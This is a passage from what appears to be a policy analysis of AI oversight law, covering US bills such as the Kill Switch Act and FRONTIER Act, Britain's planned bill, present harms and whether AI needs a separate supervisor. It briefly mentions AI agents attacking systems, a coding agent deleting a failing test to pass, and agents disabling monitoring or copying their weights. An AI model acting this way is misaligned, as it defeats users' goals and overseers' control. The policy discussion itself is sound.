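Both bills fall short, because the Kill Switch Act has a low threshold but lets the department act only after something has gone wrong, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act in advance but only against an imminent disaster. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, but the Secretary would have struggled to show that the attack put 50 lives or $1 billion at immediate risk. The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of such a risk, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills if it wanted both.

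Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text does not include everything the company wants in law, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise the draft. Part of the criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which sets almost identical thresholds for stopping a model.

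None of these proposals is law. Both House bills date from 23 July and were still in committee at the end of November. They will expire if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. If it fails, he will be well placed to try again, because he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

The FRONTIER Act may change. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wants to add rules on containment because of the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a version that would instead let states keep stricter laws, but its text had not been published by the end of the month.

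In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were preparing a separate bill in September. Semafor considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would cover catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", a scope that would leave out most of what agents did in 2026. House Democrats have also discussed a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena witnesses, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Such a committee could demand a company's records without waiting for any of these bills to pass, but it could not order the company to change a model.

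### Britain's promised bill

The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give what is now the AI Security Institute more independence from ministers. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill.

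Binding agreements would secure the institute's access to models but give it no power over their release. The government would have to decide whether to give that power to the institute, which would make companies somewhat less open with it, or to another body that acts on the institute's findings.

### Present harms

Rights groups have good reason to worry that a wider mandate could draw staff and attention away from ordinary systems. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and pushed many of them into debt. One of its tools was a risk-scoring system that used nationality as an indicator. Nobody had lost control of the software, but the data protection authority still needed people to investigate, and the victims needed an institution that would take a routine administrative system seriously.

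If a supervisor with ten AI specialists takes on loss of control without new funding, it has to move specialists off cases like this one. The new work may also be more attractive, since a rogue agent gets more press coverage than a biased form. The civil society organisations in Hacker and colleagues' study warned that reform must not erode protections, particularly against biometric surveillance. From their point of view, companies could benefit if regulators focused on future disasters while present systems kept treating people unfairly.

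The incidents of 2026 show that the risk is not speculative, but the objection about staff still stands, and none of the incidents hurt anyone as badly as the Dutch scandal did. A government that widens a mandate should therefore fund the new work separately and protect the money for existing cases. Some of the new work also helps with those cases. Narrow permissions and reliable logs help an equality body reconstruct an unfair decision just as they help a security engineer reconstruct a break-in. Tests of whether a model will copy its own weights are expensive and do not have this second use.

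### Vague powers and duplicate reports

Companies object that they cannot comply with a duty whose limits nobody can identify. The Kill Switch Act illustrates the problem. A coding agent that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. If a company's agents handle ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 goes wrong this way, the company has 100 possible loss-of-control scenarios to report every day. The department could order a shutdown over any of them if it considered that proportionate.

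Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, objects that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and appeal to a federal appeals court, but the request to reconsider would not suspend the order, and it would fail automatically if the department did not answer within five days. Abuse is plausible, because a government in a dispute with a developer could be tempted to use a shutdown order as leverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that when Anthropic published its policy proposals in June, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk.

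Better drafting would fix much of this. Legislators could replace references to unintended goals with events an engineer can recognise, such as an agent disabling its monitoring, getting past a security barrier or copying its weights. They could also require a court to confirm a shutdown within days. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Secretary to justify an order at an expedited hearing.

Duplicate reporting is harder to prevent through drafting. In the EU, if an AI agent breaks into a system and exposes customer data, reports can be required under the AI Act, the GDPR and cybersecurity law, each with its own deadline and recipient. Companies in Hacker and colleagues' study complained about redundant documents and conflicting definitions, and some described responses such as avoiding high-risk products or calculated non-compliance. The sample was small and the German AI Association, an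 industry group, supported the study, but the complaint is easy to verify from the laws themselves. A single form sent to every competent authority would remove most of the burden and let a privacy regulator and the AI Office see that they were looking at the same agent.

Smaller firms have a stronger complaint than large ones. The American bills mostly avoid this problem by setting high thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires independent verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An autonomy threshold in the EU would reach far more companies, including start-ups that build agents on someone else's model.

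### Leaving it to security agencies or institutes

Perhaps security agencies should do this work instead of product inspectors or rights bodies. An escaped agent behaves much like an intruder, and security agencies already know how to trace intruders, work through the night and handle secret information. The Kill Switch Act follows this reasoning. So does a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would put an AI evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, as Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reports. That department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience of testing dangerous technology in secret.

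The argument is convincing for the first days after a break-in but less so after that. A security agency wants to fix the vulnerability, as the cybersecurity team did after the Medicare incident, and may never ask why the AI agent attacked. If the agency also spies, its secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how it uses its access to models. A specialist institute is better at studying deception but, like the British one, usually cannot give orders.

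Both still depend on ordinary supervisors to notice problems in hospitals, banks and offices, because a security agency has no reason to monitor, for example, how an AI agent ranks people on a waiting list.

### One supervisor or two

Hacker and colleagues call for unified oversight structures, while the American bills and Australia's plan assign oversight of the most advanced models to a dedicated official or body. A joint supervisor would handle discrimination, unsafe products and loss of control, whereas a separate one would deal only with dangerous behaviour by advanced models and leave the rest to existing authorities.

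| | One joint supervisor | A separate supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Testers and sector experts share cases, but routine complaints can take up the testers' time | Can recruit for one difficult field, but knows little about hospitals or hiring |
| Independence | Less reliant on a few companies | Deals with a handful of companies, which may also be its staff's former or future employers |
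| Speed | No referrals between bodies | Fast in clear cases, slow when a case could belong to either body |
| Conflict of aims | Managers settle it internally, often out of sight | Each body argues for its own aim in public |

Conflicting aims have caused older supervisors the most trouble. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it in 1974, because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. Britain's Financial Services Authority supervised both the soundness of banks and their treatment of customers. After the financial crisis, Parliament divided these tasks between two bodies. The AI Office resembles the Atomic Energy Commission in that some of its teams promote the use of AI while others supervise it. The US Commerce Department, which would enforce the FRONTIER Act, also exists largely to help American business.

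A joint body would be faster once it existed, because nobody would have to wait up to four months for the AI Office to decide whether to take a case. But a merger takes years and faces a legal obstacle in the EU. Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and the Court of Justice has interpreted that requirement strictly, so legislators could not simply merge data protection authorities into an office of the Commission.

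A separate supervisor for advanced models is therefore the more realistic choice in Europe, where the AI Office already does part of that job. The office's supervision would have to be independent of the teams that promote AI. National authorities would also need a quick way to send it cases they do not understand, such as a hospital agent that has reordered a waiting list for no reason anyone can find. The authority that supervises the hospital should keep the power to suspend the agent in the meantime, because patients cannot safely wait until the model's behaviour is explained.
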